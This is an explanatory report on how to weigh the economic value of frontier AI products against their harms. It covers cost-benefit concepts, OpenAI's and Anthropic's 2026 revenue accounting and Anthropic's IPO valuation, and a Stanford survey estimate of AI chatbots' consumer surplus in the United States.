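# The economic value of frontier AI products compared with their harms

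## What revenue, value and harm mean in economics

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the products built on them, such as the chatbots and coding assistants that OpenAI and Anthropic sell. People and firms pay for these products, save work with them and enjoy them, but the products also play a part in computer break-ins, fraud, injuries and lawsuits. It is hard to say whether the gains outweigh the harms, partly because the published figures cannot be meaningfully added together as they stand. They measure different things, such as a company's sales, the hours a programmer saves, the price of a share and the damages a claimant asks for.

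Economists use cost-benefit analysis to make such figures comparable, and governments have written manuals for it. Two comprehensive manuals are EPA (2024), the US Environmental Protection Agency's guidelines for economic analyses, and HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), which UK officials must follow when they propose significant public spending. Neither is about AI, but their concepts apply to it with little change.

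### Revenue, value added and GDP

Revenue is what a seller takes in from its customers. Companies, including AI companies, report it readily, but it overstates what the seller has produced because part of it pays for things that other firms made. Value added is a producer's sales minus what it bought from others to make what it sold. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) gives the example of a kayak maker. The firm's sales are its gross output, and the fibreglass, rubber, aluminium and energy it uses up are its intermediate inputs. The difference is value added, which goes to the employee as pay, to the government as tax and to the owner as profit.

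Gross domestic product (GDP) is the total value added within a country in a period. Suppose a cloud company that buys nothing from other companies sells $60 of computing to an AI developer, which uses it to sell $100 of subscriptions. Their revenues total $160, but value added is $60 at the cloud company and $40 at the developer, or $100 in all, which is what the final customers paid. Adding together the revenue of chip makers, cloud firms and AI developers likewise counts some of the same money more than once.

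GDP has limits as a measure of benefit. The UN Statistics Division's *Glossary of macroeconomic terms and definitions* explains that national accountants value things at the prices at which they are or could be exchanged. A cheap product therefore adds little to GDP, however much its users like it. Harm can also raise GDP. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* gives the examples of spending on repairs and clean-up after accidents, pollution and natural disasters.

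### What buyers and sellers gain

Economists measure the benefit of a product using consumer surplus, which is the difference between the most buyers would have paid for it and its price. Producer surplus is what sellers receive beyond the cost of supplying the product.

Suppose an AI tool saves a firm $50 of work. The firm pays $20 for it, and the seller spends $15 to supply it. The firm gains $30 and the seller gains $5, so the total gain is $35. Adding the $20 of revenue to the $50 of saved work would overstate the gain as $70, because the $20 comes out of the firm's $50, and $15 of it goes on electricity, equipment and staff time that could have produced something else. The price determines how the firm and the seller split the gain. If the seller raises it to $30 and the firm still buys, the firm's gain falls to $20, the seller's rises to $15, and the total stays at $35.

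The $50 depends on the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the product. HM Treasury calls this "business as usual" and requires officials to compare every other option with it. If the firm would otherwise have done the work by hand, $50 is right. If it would have bought a rival tool that saves $45 of work, at the same price and cost of supply, the new tool adds only $5. The saving also depends on the firm putting the freed time to use, because it does not save $50 if staff stay on the payroll with nothing to do.

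The $15 does not account for the cost of training the model. EPA measures producer surplus against marginal cost, which is the cost of supplying one more unit, and training costs the same however many customers the developer has. A developer can therefore earn a surplus on every sale and still lose money overall. HM Treasury tells officials to ignore sunk costs, those already incurred and beyond recovery, when they decide what to do next. That is sound advice for a decision, but anyone assessing in retrospect whether a model has paid for itself has to subtract its training cost once.

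The tool is an input to the buyer's business, so GDP does not rise while the firm keeps selling the same goods at the same prices. It rises by $35 once the freed workers produce $50 of other things, because the tool drew $15 of resources away from other uses. An analyst who adds this growth in GDP to firms' savings therefore counts the same gain twice. Most of household users' surplus is never counted in GDP, so researchers have to estimate it in other ways.

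One way to measure a product's value to its users is to ask about their willingness to accept, which is the smallest payment for which they would give it up. People who give up a subscription also stop paying for it, so the answer is already net of the price, as Stanford Digital Economy Lab points out. The alternative is to ask how much people would pay to get the product. In standard theory, people would demand more to forgo a price cut than they would pay to obtain it, so the choice of question affects the size of the answer.

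### Harm to people outside the sale

An external cost is harm to people other than the buyer and seller that isn't included in the price. In EPA's example, a standard one, smoke from a factory makes households downwind ill, and the factory's owner has no reason to count their illness as a cost of production.

Suppose each sale of the $20 tool carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a leak that costs outsiders $8,000. The expected loss is the sum of each possible loss multiplied by its probability, which here is $8. Subtracting that from the $35 that the buyer and seller gain together leaves $27, so this sale still benefits people as a whole. Some other sales do not. A second firm that would save $21 of work will also buy the tool because it gains $1, and the seller makes its usual $5. Their combined gain is $6, but the expected loss to outsiders is $8, so the sale leaves people as a whole $2 worse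 off. When buyers and sellers do not bear the external costs of a product, the market supplies too much of it.

The result depends heavily on the probability. At a chance of about 1 in 229, the expected damage from the first sale would reach $35 and cancel the gain. HM Treasury calls such a break-even figure a switching value. It is often more useful than a single estimate, because a reader who distrusts the estimate can still judge whether the true probability is likely to be above or below the switching value. HM Treasury also warns that probabilities are often subjective, and that the usual ranges around an estimate can miss rare outcomes with extreme costs.

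Now suppose a court orders the seller to pay the outsiders for their losses, an average of $8 a sale. The seller goes from a gain of $5 to a loss of $3, the outsiders break even, and the total is still $27. The payment is a transfer, which moves money from one party to another without changing total resources. Taxes and fines are also transfers. An analyst who subtracts both the damage and the compensation for it counts the damage twice. Lawyers' time is different because it uses up resources. Theft is similar, since the thief gains what the victim loses, but the time and money people spend on locks and recovery use up resources. Most people would refuse to count the thief's gain. That is reasonable, but it is a judgment about whose gains matter, and it can change the total considerably.

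Economists usually measure harms that are deaths by the value of a statistical life, which is the sum people would jointly pay for small risk reductions that together prevent one expected death. In the example in EPA's *Mortality Risk Valuation*, 100,000 people would each pay $100 on average to cut their own risk of dying in the next year by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. This does not estimate what anyone would pay to save a particular person from certain death. US agencies use different values. EPA's default is $7.4 million in 2006 dollars, which its analysts update to the year of their study. The Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) now gives $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025. At that value, a product that raised the risk of death by one in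 a million for each of 10 million users would impose an expected cost of $142 million.

Products can also harm the people who use them, in which case what users paid is a poor guide to what they gained. Acemoglu (2025), in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, suggests that some of the new work AI creates, such as designing algorithms for online manipulation, may have negative social value. According to *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, he draws on studies of social media to calculate that revenue from such work raises GDP by 2% while welfare falls by 0.72%. The post objects that he gives no evidence that AI's harms will resemble those of social media. Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), a blog post on an earlier version of the paper, likewise finds no empirical argument that most new AI goods would be bad. These objections to the 0.72%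 figure look right, but sales and welfare could still move in opposite directions even if the figure is wrong.

### Flows, stocks and money due later

A flow happens over a period, such as a year's output or a month's sales, while a stock is a position at a point in time, such as a building, a debt or the market value of a company. *Flows, stocks and accounting rules* (2021), a chapter from the United Nations' manual of national accounting, treats these as the two basic forms of information about an economy. *Stocks and Flows*, an encyclopedia article, compares a stock to the water in a bathtub and a flow to the water that runs in from the tap or out through the drain.

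A company's market value cannot be added to its annual revenue or profit. Market value is a stock, measured in dollars, while revenue and profit are flows, measured in dollars per year. They also overlap, because a share price reflects the profits that investors expect. Suppose an asset earns its owner $10 a year forever. If buyers want a 5% return, they will pay $200 for it. That $200 is today's price for all the future $10 payments, so reporting "$210 of value" would count the first year's earnings twice.

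Data centres involve both a flow and a stock. Construction spending is a flow, and it enters GDP in the year it happens. The finished building and its chips are a stock, which loses value each year through wear and obsolescence. This loss is called depreciation, and GDP is "gross" because statisticians do not subtract it. Whether the building was worth its cost depends on what it later produces.

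Those later benefits have to be converted to present value, their worth today, before they can be compared with money spent now. The present value of a future sum is that sum divided by (1 + *r*)ⁿ, where *r* is the yearly interest rate and *n* is the number of years. In the February 2026 edition of the Green Book, the standard rate is 3.5% a year after inflation, which makes £1,000 of benefit in year five worth £842 now. An investor who demands 10% would value the same £1,000 at £621. Analysts who agree on what a data centre will earn can therefore disagree about whether to build it if they use different rates.

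### The sum, and four questions to put to a figure

With these pieces the general formula is short:

net benefit = user surplus + seller surplus − external costs

Write *V* for what the product is worth to the user, *P* for its price, *C* for the cost of supplying it and *E* for the expected harm to outsiders. Then

net benefit = (*V* − *P*) + (*P* − *C*) − *E* = *V* − *C* − *E*

The price cancels out, which for the tool leaves 50 − 15 − 8 = 27. Every term is a difference from the counterfactual. Any harm to users is subtracted from *V*, and any benefits to outsiders are added. Some effects have no credible price. HM Treasury includes national security among these and asks officials to describe such effects in numbers or words, since omitting them would amount to valuing them at zero.

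Few published figures about AI come in the form the formula needs. Four questions help to place each one:

- Whose gain or loss is it? Revenue belongs to the seller, and a fine is a loss to the payer and a gain to the treasury. An estimate for American users leaves out everyone else.
- Over what period? A month's sales multiplied by twelve, a year's output and the whole-life cost of a building are not comparable until someone converts them.
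- Compared with what? Fraud that criminals would have committed anyway is no cost of AI, just as work that an older tool would have saved is no benefit of it.
- Is it already counted elsewhere? Saved work overlaps with growth in GDP, share prices with profits, and compensation with the damage it makes good.

### Who should bear the losses

A positive total does not determine who should bear the losses. Economists often apply the Kaldor-Hicks test, under which a change is an improvement if the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off. The tool passes because the buyer and seller together gain $35 and could easily pay the outsiders $8. The test does not require them to pay. It also counts every dollar equally, so $8 lost by someone who can barely pay the rent counts for less than $30 saved by a profitable firm. The EPA treats whether and how the winners should compensate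 the losers as a value judgment and a separate decision for government.

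## OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue in 2026

OpenAI makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic makes Claude. News reports most often quote each company's annualised revenue, which is a recent month's or quarter's sales scaled up to a full year. The result depends on which sales the company counts and which period it scales up. In the autumn of 2026, both choices caused confusion about OpenAI's revenue.

### Gross and net recording

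On 29 September, *Scoop* (Mills, 2026), a report for the news site Axios, put OpenAI's annualised revenue at nearly $70 billion. Nine days later, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) put it at $50 billion. The higher figure came from information for investors who wanted to compare OpenAI with Anthropic on equal terms, so the difference did not reflect a fall in sales.

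Both companies sell some of their AI through cloud partners, which keep a share of what the customer pays. Anthropic records the customer's full payment as revenue and the partner's share as an expense (gross recording). OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales (net recording). The $70 billion figure includes the full value of OpenAI's partner sales, which is how Anthropic would have recorded them.

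Suppose a customer pays $100 for an AI service through a cloud company that keeps $20, and the developer spends $50 to supply the service.

| | Gross recording | Net recording |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's revenue | $100 | $80 |
| Partner's share, listed as an expense | $20 | none |
| Cost of supplying the service | $50 | $50 |
| Developer's profit | $30 | $30 |
| Profit as a share of revenue | 30% | 37.5% |

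A developer that switched from net to gross recording would report 25% more revenue from the same sales. Its profit and value added would not change, because the extra revenue and the extra expense cancel out.

US accounting rules allow both methods, depending on whether the developer is the principal in the sale or only an agent. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026) quotes the accounting professor Francine McKenna, who says this depends largely on who controls the customer relationship and who is responsible for delivering the product. She adds that two companies with the same business model can reach different conclusions.

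Whether revenue is recorded gross or net matters fairly little for Anthropic. A person familiar with its finances told Axios that net recording would lower its revenue by 6–10%. The Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn reported in a headline that Amazon and Google bring in 47% of Anthropic's revenue and take 16 cents of each dollar. If that means each dollar they bring in, net recording would lower Anthropic's revenue by about 7.5%, which is within the range given to Axios.

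OpenAI's adjustment is much larger, since $20 billion is 29% of $70 billion. Either partners keep a far larger share of OpenAI's sales than of Anthropic's, or the $70 billion included something besides the partners' share. According to 董's *万亿估值背后的“数字口径游戏”*, a Wallstreetcn article that relays Bloomberg's reporting, investors tried to compare the two companies on the same basis and concluded that they lacked the information to do it accurately. The $70 billion is therefore a rough conversion at best.

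### From one month's sales to a year's

No accounting standard specifies how to annualise revenue. The simplest way is to multiply the past month's revenue by 12, which is how Palazzolo, Woo and Efrati define annualised revenue in *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Doubles to $3.4 Billion Since Late 2023*. Anthropic multiplies its last 28 days of usage-based sales by 13 and adds 12 times its monthly subscription income, according to a Reuters Breakingviews column quoted by Willison (2026). For example, $4 billion of usage-based sales in 28 days and $1 billion of subscriptions in a month would give annualised revenue of $52 billion plus $12 billion, or $64 billion.

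When sales are growing, annualised revenue is well above the past year's actual revenue. OpenAI's annualised revenue was $21.4 billion at the end of 2025, according to Reuters' *OpenAI tops $25 billion in annualized revenue, The Information reports* (2026), but The Daily Upside reports that its revenue for the whole year was $13.1 billion. Anthropic's 2025 revenue was about $4.6 billion, while the annualised figure it gave at the time was over $9 billion. Growth alone can produce gaps this large. If sales rise 10% every month for a year, the last month's sales multiplied by 12 are 60% more than the year's total.

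OpenAI took in about $10 billion from July to September 2026, as Dina reports in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026), and told investors that it ended September with roughly $50 billion in annualised revenue. Multiplying the quarter's revenue by four gives only about $40 billion. If the $50 billion is September's sales multiplied by 12, OpenAI took in about $4.2 billion in September and $5.8 billion in July and August together.

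OpenAI's revenue for the whole year will be lower still. Revenue grew 18% in the second quarter to $6.7 billion, which implies about $5.7 billion in the first. A fourth quarter at September's rate would add $12.5 billion and bring the 2026 total to about $35 billion, half the $70 billion figure. In October, OpenAI expected the same total, according to people familiar with the matter cited by Bloomberg.

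### What the two companies spent

OpenAI's adjusted operating loss in the third quarter was $10.9 billion, so it spent about $2.09 for every dollar of revenue. The adjusted loss fell from 150% of revenue in the second quarter to 109% in the third because sales grew faster than losses. The adjusted figure leaves out employees' pay in shares, which came to $2.6 billion in the quarter according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), a Chinese report that relays the Wall Street Journal. Including it raises the loss to $13.5 billion. An operating loss also differs from cash spent, since companies record some costs before or after they pay them.

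More is public about Anthropic, which had to disclose its accounts before it could sell shares to the public. It filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 26 October and an amended version on 2 November. *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) sets out the accounts for the first half of the year. Revenue was $16.3 billion, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier. Computing and infrastructure cost $8.95 billion, staff cost $3.15 billion, and sales, marketing and partnerships cost $3.17 billion. Total expenses, including smaller items, were about $17 billion, which left an operating loss of $693 million.

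Anthropic seems better described as close to break-even than as profitable. Leaving out pay in shares and non-cash gifts to charity turns the loss into an adjusted profit of $1.62 billion, and the business took in $3.93 billion more cash than it paid out. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) calls the company profitable, citing the cash. But pay in shares is a real cost to the existing owners, and Anthropic attributes the positive cash flow partly to when customers paid and when it paid suppliers.

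Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third, when it bought $5 billion of short-term computing (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). The $567 million is not comparable with OpenAI's $10.9 billion, because only OpenAI's figure is adjusted.

| July–September 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic |
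|---|---|---|
| Revenue | about $10 billion | $16.96 billion |
| Partner sales | own share only, for some sales | recorded in full |
| Adjusted operating result | −$10.9 billion | about +$2.5 billion |
| Adjusted result as a share of revenue | −109% | +15% |
| Operating result with pay in shares included | about −$13.5 billion | −$0.57 billion |

Net recording would take Anthropic's revenue down to somewhere between $15.3 billion and $15.9 billion, still more than half as much again as OpenAI's.

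Anthropic's accounts also give a rough estimate of its value added, which is what its staff, its owners and the government receive, before subtracting depreciation. Subtracting the operating loss of $0.69 billion from the $3.15 billion that staff received in the first half of 2026 gives about $2.5 billion, or 15% of revenue. The true figure also includes depreciation on any equipment Anthropic owns, and it would be higher still if statisticians counted model training as investment. Even so, most of what customers paid went to other companies, especially those that supply Anthropic's computing.

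Anthropic has committed to pay those suppliers far more than its customers have committed to pay it. Its computing commitments stood at $895.4 billion in the amended filing, about 13 times its annualized third-quarter revenue, and some contracts require it to pay for capacity it does not use. Usage-based sales made up 80% of its first-half revenue, and much of its revenue comes without a long-term commitment.

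### Adding up sales along the supply chain

Suppose a customer pays $100 to a company that makes an AI app. The app maker pays $60 of that to an AI developer for the use of a model, and the developer pays $40 to a cloud company for computing. The three companies report total sales of $200 ($100, $60 and $40), but the customer spent only $100. If the cloud company buys nothing from others, the value added is $100, with $40 at the app maker, $20 at the developer and $40 at the cloud company.

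Anthropic's contract to rent computing from SpaceX is one real link in such a chain. The price is $1.25 billion a month, or $15 billion over a full year, according to SpaceX's prospectus, as cited in capefearadvisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. SpaceX reports that money as revenue, and Anthropic has to recover the cost from its own customers. Some of those customers resell Claude inside their own products and report the same money as revenue a third time.

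Gross recording can also count the same money twice. In the earlier example, the developer reports $100 and the cloud company can report its $20 share, so a $100 payment can produce $120 of reported sales. If the customer is a business, even the $100 is not final spending, because the business uses the app to make something else and recovers the cost in its prices.

### Revenue as a measure of value

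Well-informed buyers pay no more for a product than they expect it to be worth, so revenue is a minimum for the value they expect, before subtracting the cost of supply or harm to outsiders. It leaves out their surplus, the value beyond what they pay, which researchers try to estimate with surveys. It also leaves out most free use. OpenAI has over 100 million paying users, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026), but people who use ChatGPT without paying add to OpenAI's revenue only through advertising. Advertisers pay for users' attention, and the amount has little to do with how useful the answers are.

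Falling prices widen the gap between revenue and economic value. Prices for the leading US models fell by almost a quarter in the weeks after mid-July 2026, according to Benzinga's *OpenAI Annualized Revenue Tops $40 Billion Ahead of $1 Trillion IPO Push*. Gizmodo reported that OpenAI cut the price of one model, Terra, by 80%. Suppose a developer cuts its price from $10 to $2 and sales rise from 100 units to 400. Revenue falls from $1,000 to $800. Buyers save $800 on the first 100 units, which is a transfer from the developer. The other 300 units are new sales, each worth between $2 and $10 to its buyer. If those units cost less than $2 each to supply, society is better off even though revenue has fallen.

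Revenue can also make a product look more valuable than it is. Suppose a subscription costs $30 to supply, sells for $20 and is worth $25 to the subscriber. The subscriber gains $5 and the seller loses $10, which its investors cover. Each sale adds $20 to revenue but leaves the subscriber and seller $5 worse off overall. OpenAI's losses are large enough that some of its sales may be like this, but they don't prove it. The losses include the cost of developing later models as well as the cost of serving today's customers, and a company can make money on every subscription but lose money overall because it spends heavily on research.

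Some revenue also comes from firms that are still finding out whether the tools help them. Customers who pay by use can leave quickly, so those who stay presumably find the tools worth paying for. More than 1,900 customers each brought Anthropic at least $1 million in the year to September 2026, a large sum for a trial. But Anthropic's first-half revenue was 14 times the previous year's, so most of this spending is too recent to show whether customers will continue it once they have measured the results.

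Revenue can also grow by taking business from rivals. OpenAI lost ground to Anthropic in coding and in sales to businesses, according to Semafor's *OpenAI reportedly misses key internal revenue* (2026). When a customer moves $1 million of spending from one developer to the other, the second developer's revenue rises by $1 million, but society gains only the difference in value between the two products. Switching between these two companies can't explain their recent growth, though, because their combined revenue rose from about $18 billion in the second quarter to $27 billion in the third. Some of the increase may have come at the expense of other AI developers, older software or outside contractors, but company accounts don't show how much.

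### What Anthropic's share price measures

Investors bought 1.127 billion shares at $83 each in Anthropic's initial public offering, which closed on 20 November 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). Nearly all of the roughly $93.5 billion went to the company, and the rest went to existing shareholders. None of it is revenue, because investors were buying a claim on later profits.

In October, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* that Anthropic's public listing could value the company at between $1.5 trillion and $2 trillion. The gap between those figures is about 29 times Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. Past sales could not determine the right price within that range, because it depends on profits that Anthropic has yet to make.

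An investor who wants a return of 10% a year would pay $1.5 trillion, the bottom of that range, for a company that earned $150 billion of profit every year forever. In the third quarter, Anthropic had revenue of $68 billion at an annual rate and made an operating loss. To justify that price, its annual profit would have to reach more than twice its current annualized revenue, and even more if the profits took years to arrive.

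Two valuations of Anthropic made before the sale differed by a factor of ten, mostly because nobody knows how large the market for AI will be or how much of it Anthropic will keep. Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University, valued the company at $1.48 trillion on the assumption that its revenue would approach $1 trillion within ten years, according to 金融界's *“幼儿园小朋友”要冲万亿营收？* (2026). His range for revenue in 2036 ran from $200 billion to $1.5 trillion. The research firm New Constructs thought Anthropic might be worth $144 billion. It calculated that a price of $2 trillion, which some expected at the time, would require profits twice those of the chip maker Nvidia by 2035, as Dina reports in *‘Most ridiculous IPO of 2026’* (2026). Damodaran argued in *The Anthropic Prospectus Arrives* (2026) that investors would price the company on measures such as annualised revenue instead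 of estimating what it was worth.

Changes in Anthropic's share price also appear in company accounts, where readers can mistake them for results of the business. Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026. About $72.4 billion of it came from convertible notes and similar instruments, a kind of debt that investors can exchange for shares and that therefore grew in value as Anthropic's valuation rose. Amazon, which owns Anthropic shares, raised their value in its accounts by about $50.5 billion in the second quarter, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. Both entries reflect the rising price of Anthropic's shares rather than the value its customers received.

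Even a perfectly accurate share price would measure only what the owners stand to gain. It would exclude users' surplus, and it would include harm to outsiders only to the extent that investors expect Anthropic to pay for it. Anthropic warns in its filing that a severe enough AI incident could cause more damage than the insurance industry can cover. Shareholders can lose no more than the value of their shares, so other people would bear any damage beyond what the company and its insurers could pay, and the share price would not reflect that damage.

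## What American users would need to be paid to give up AI

Company accounts leave out consumer surplus. The most detailed attempt to measure it for AI chatbots in the United States is a study by Erik Brynjolfsson, Avinash Collis, Felix Eggers, Sophia Kazinnik and David Nguyen, which the Stanford Digital Economy Lab published in April 2026. The researchers estimate that American users receive $172 billion a year in consumer surplus. The estimate is based on about 1,900 people's answers to a hypothetical question, and it depends heavily on the minority who would refuse large sums to give up AI chatbots.

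### One question with a random price

The researchers recruited American adults through the online survey platform Prolific, with quotas for age, gender and ethnicity, and screened out anyone who had never used generative AI (AI that produces text, images, audio or video). They surveyed 1,491 users in July 2025 and 2,000 in March 2026, of whom 1,908 remained after data cleaning. They asked participants whether they would give up AI tools such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Copilot for one month, starting the next morning, in exchange for a stated sum. Each person saw only one sum, chosen at random from $1, $10, $20, $50, $100, $200 and $500.

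A person's willingness to accept is the smallest payment they would take to give up AI. Their answer to a single offer shows only whether that amount is above or below the offer, so somebody who refuses $50 might want $51 or $5,000. Researchers can estimate a demand curve by offering different amounts to different groups and measuring how the share who would keep AI falls as the offer rises. *Using massive online choice experiments to measure changes in well-being* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers, 2019) used the same method to value free services such as Facebook and search engines.

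Collis's *Measuring the consumer benefits of digital technologies and AI* reports an earlier survey of 2,000 people, from the end of 2024, and gives the share who would give up AI at each price.

| Offer for a month without AI | $1 | $3 | $7 | $20 | $55 | $150 | $400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share who would keep AI | 55.9% | 50.6% | 46.5% | 42.1% | 28.4% | 27.5% | 12.2% |

The average willingness to accept is the area under this curve. A person who wants at least $60 keeps AI at every offer below $60, so adding up the share of people who keep AI at each dollar amount counts that person 60 times. Joining the points with straight lines, from 100% at $0 to 12.2% at $400, gives an area of $98, which is the average Collis reports. About $50 of that comes from the part of the curve between $150 and $400.

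For the 2026 study the researchers fitted a smooth curve, called a logit curve, to the answers:

share who accept an offer of *p* dollars = Λ(α + β ln *p*)

Here Λ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns any number into a share between 0 and 1, and α and β are the two numbers that make the curve fit the answers best. Because the formula uses the logarithm of the offer, a rise from $10 to $20 has the same effect inside the brackets as a rise from $100 to $200. Half of users accept when the expression in brackets equals zero, so

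median = exp(−α/β)

The mean is again the area under the curve of people who keep AI:

mean = ∫₀⁵⁰⁰ [1 − Λ(α + β ln *p*)] d*p*

The mean is capped at $500, the highest offer, so a person who would want $5,000 is counted as wanting $500. In March 2026, the median payment users would need to give up AI was $11.48 a month, and the capped mean was $124.50.

### From one user to the whole country

To get a national total, the researchers multiplied the mean by the number of users and by 12 months. They took the number of users from a separate survey (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall*). About 56% of adults aged 18 to 64, or 115.33 million people, used generative AI for any purpose in late 2025.

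$124.50 × 115.33 million × 12 = $172.3 billion a year

Putting the median into the same formula gives a total less than a tenth as large:

$11.48 × 115.33 million × 12 = $15.9 billion a year

Half of users would give up AI for a month for $11.48 or less, but multiplying this median by the number of users doesn't give the total they would need. Suppose five users would need $0, $2, $11, $100 and $500. Together they would need $613, which is five times the mean of $122.60. Five times the median is only $55, because the median doesn't reflect how much the top two users want. If the answers are reliable, the mean is therefore the right basis for a total. The $16 billion would be correct only if the average user valued AI no more than the middle one does.

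The total value to users is the mean answer multiplied by the number of users. A few extreme answers barely move the median, so a reader who distrusts the high answers will naturally prefer it. But that distrust is a reason to re-estimate the mean without the suspect answers, rather than to calculate the total from the median.

### The estimates from 2024 to July 2026

Collis and Brynjolfsson (2025) used the 2024 survey to produce the first estimate, published in the Wall Street Journal as *AI’s Overlooked $97 Billion Contribution to the Economy*. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab now keeps a tracker, whose latest total is for July 2026.

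| Survey | Mean per month | Median per month | Users | Surplus per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | $98 | between $3 and $7 | 82.3 million | $97 billion |
| July 2025 | $98 | $3.39 or $2.27 | 98.8 million | $116 billion |
| March 2026 | $124.50 | $11.48 | 115.3 million | $172 billion |
| July 2026 | slightly below March | – | more than 122 million | $183 billion |

The April 2026 paper gives two different medians for July 2025. Its table lists $3.39, which the text rounds to $3.40, but the text also gives $2.27 twice. Depending on which figure is correct, the median either more than tripled or rose fivefold by March 2026. This doesn't affect the totals, because they use the mean. Medians this low can also vary widely between surveys. A survey of 502 people in December 2024 found a median of $0.52, far below the median in the larger survey from about the same time.

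The growth from July 2025 to March 2026 is probably overstated. The researchers combined their July 2025 valuations with an adoption rate of 48%, which Bick and colleagues had measured in February 2025. By August 2025 the rate was 55%. Using that rate raises the July 2025 total to about $133 billion and lowers the growth between July and March from 48% to 29%. The researchers acknowledge that the dates of the two surveys don't match exactly.

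According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, the total rose by another 6% between March and July 2026 but the value per user fell, so all of the growth came from new users. At March's value per user, a total of $183 billion would require 122.5 million users, and at a lower value it would require more. Such an increase is plausible, since Bick, Blandin and Deming (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Outside of Work*, found that personal use rose from 51.3% of working-age adults in the first quarter to 54.8% in the second. The value per user may have fallen because newcomers use AI less than early adopters. In the March survey, regular users had a median value $36.90 a month higher than infrequent users, the largest difference for any characteristic. A small fall could also be due to chance.

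### The users who refused $500

In March 2026, 12% of the people offered $500 to give up AI refused. If 12% of all users count at $500 each, they account for $60 of the $124.50 mean, almost half. But only about 270 people saw each offer, so the evidence for this group comes from roughly 33 refusals.

The $500 cap is conservative, as the researchers say, since some of those people would want more, but the fitted curve overstates the value. The published mean and median imply a curve on which 17% to 18% of users would refuse $500, well above the 12% who did. A curve of the same form and median, but with 12% refusing $500, has a capped mean of about $100, which would reduce the national total to about $138 billion.

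The choice of cap matters even more. On the fitted curve, a cap of $200 would give a total of about $90 billion and a cap of $1,000 about $280 billion. The total grows without limit as the cap rises, because the curve falls so slowly (β is about 0.4, and the area under the curve is infinite whenever β is 1 or less). No one can demand an infinite sum, so the curve must be wrong somewhere above $500, but the survey cannot show where. The $172 billion is better read as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

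Still, a wide gap between mean and median does not show that people answered carelessly, since it also appears when real money is at stake. Corrigan, Alhabash and colleagues (2018), in *How much is social media worth?*, ran auctions in which they paid the winners to leave Facebook. Students bidding to leave for a year asked for a mean of $2,076 and a median of $200. The mean was about ten times the median even after the researchers had excluded people who refused to bid or asked for more than $50,000.

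### Hypothetical answers and real payments

People may answer differently when no money changes hands. The researchers acknowledge this concern but reply that any bias probably affects every wave of the survey, which makes the changes over time more informative than the levels. They add that anonymity may have made people more honest about using AI. The first reply supports the estimates of growth but not the $172 billion estimate, because that is a level.

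Hypothetical answers can also be too low. In the 2019 Facebook study, Brynjolfsson and colleagues told participants that they would carry out the choice of one in every 200. Those selected who had accepted an offer would be paid after staying off Facebook for a month. The median valuation was $48.49 a month in 2016 and $37.76 in 2017. According to Collis, valuations of Facebook with real payments were 3.5 times the hypothetical ones. If the same ratio held for AI, the $172 billion would be far too low. But Facebook is a social network, which people may miss for different reasons, and a comparable test with actual behaviour towards AI is left to future work.

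Critics point instead to how few people pay for AI. In *What AI is actually worth*, a post on a personal blog, stevenc81 notes that only about 50 million of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users had a subscription in early 2026, and asks why so many people would refuse to pay $20 a month for something they value at $124.50. Much of the reason is that they can use ChatGPT for free. Declining a subscription shows that a person doesn't find the paid version's extra features worth the price, but it is little evidence of how much that person would need to be paid to give up both versions. The $124.50 is also an average, and many users value AI at less than $20.

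Subscription rates suggest, however, that the March survey's Prolific respondents are keener on AI than ordinary users. One in four reported a paid subscription. Egan, Russel and colleagues (2026), in *Competition in Generative AI*, studied the card payments of 174 million American consumers and found that 2.9% paid for at least one of four major AI services in April 2026, or roughly one in 20 of those who use AI. The survey also counted employer-paid subscriptions and tools from other companies, which explains part of the fivefold gap but probably not all of it.

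The paper acknowledges that people who join online surveys may be more digitally engaged, but responds that it surveyed only AI users and took the number of users from an outside source. This avoids overcounting users, but it does not correct the average value if respondents use AI more often than other users do. Frequent users report much higher values, so this bias probably raises the total. The user count also leaves out everyone over 64, which lowers the total by a smaller amount.

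### The question of what people would pay

The blog post also proposes dividing the mean by seven, the average ratio it cites between what people demand to give something up and what they would pay to get it. That gives about $17 a month and $24 billion a year. Its final estimate, after further reductions for substitutes, work use and extreme answers, is about $25 billion, with a range of $5 billion to $60 billion.

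Dividing by seven is hard to justify because the ratio is an average across many different goods. The researchers also reply that willingness to accept is the appropriate measure for something people already have. Still, the gap between what people would pay for a good and what they would demand to give it up is a real problem, and it can be far larger than standard theory predicts. *Social media, wasting time, and product traps* (Sunstein, 2026) reports that the median Facebook user would pay $5 a month to use the service but demand $99 to stop. Sunstein, a legal scholar, distrusts both numbers. People who have always had a service free may answer $5 in protest at the idea of a fee, while people who demand $99 may not be thinking about what else they could do with the money.

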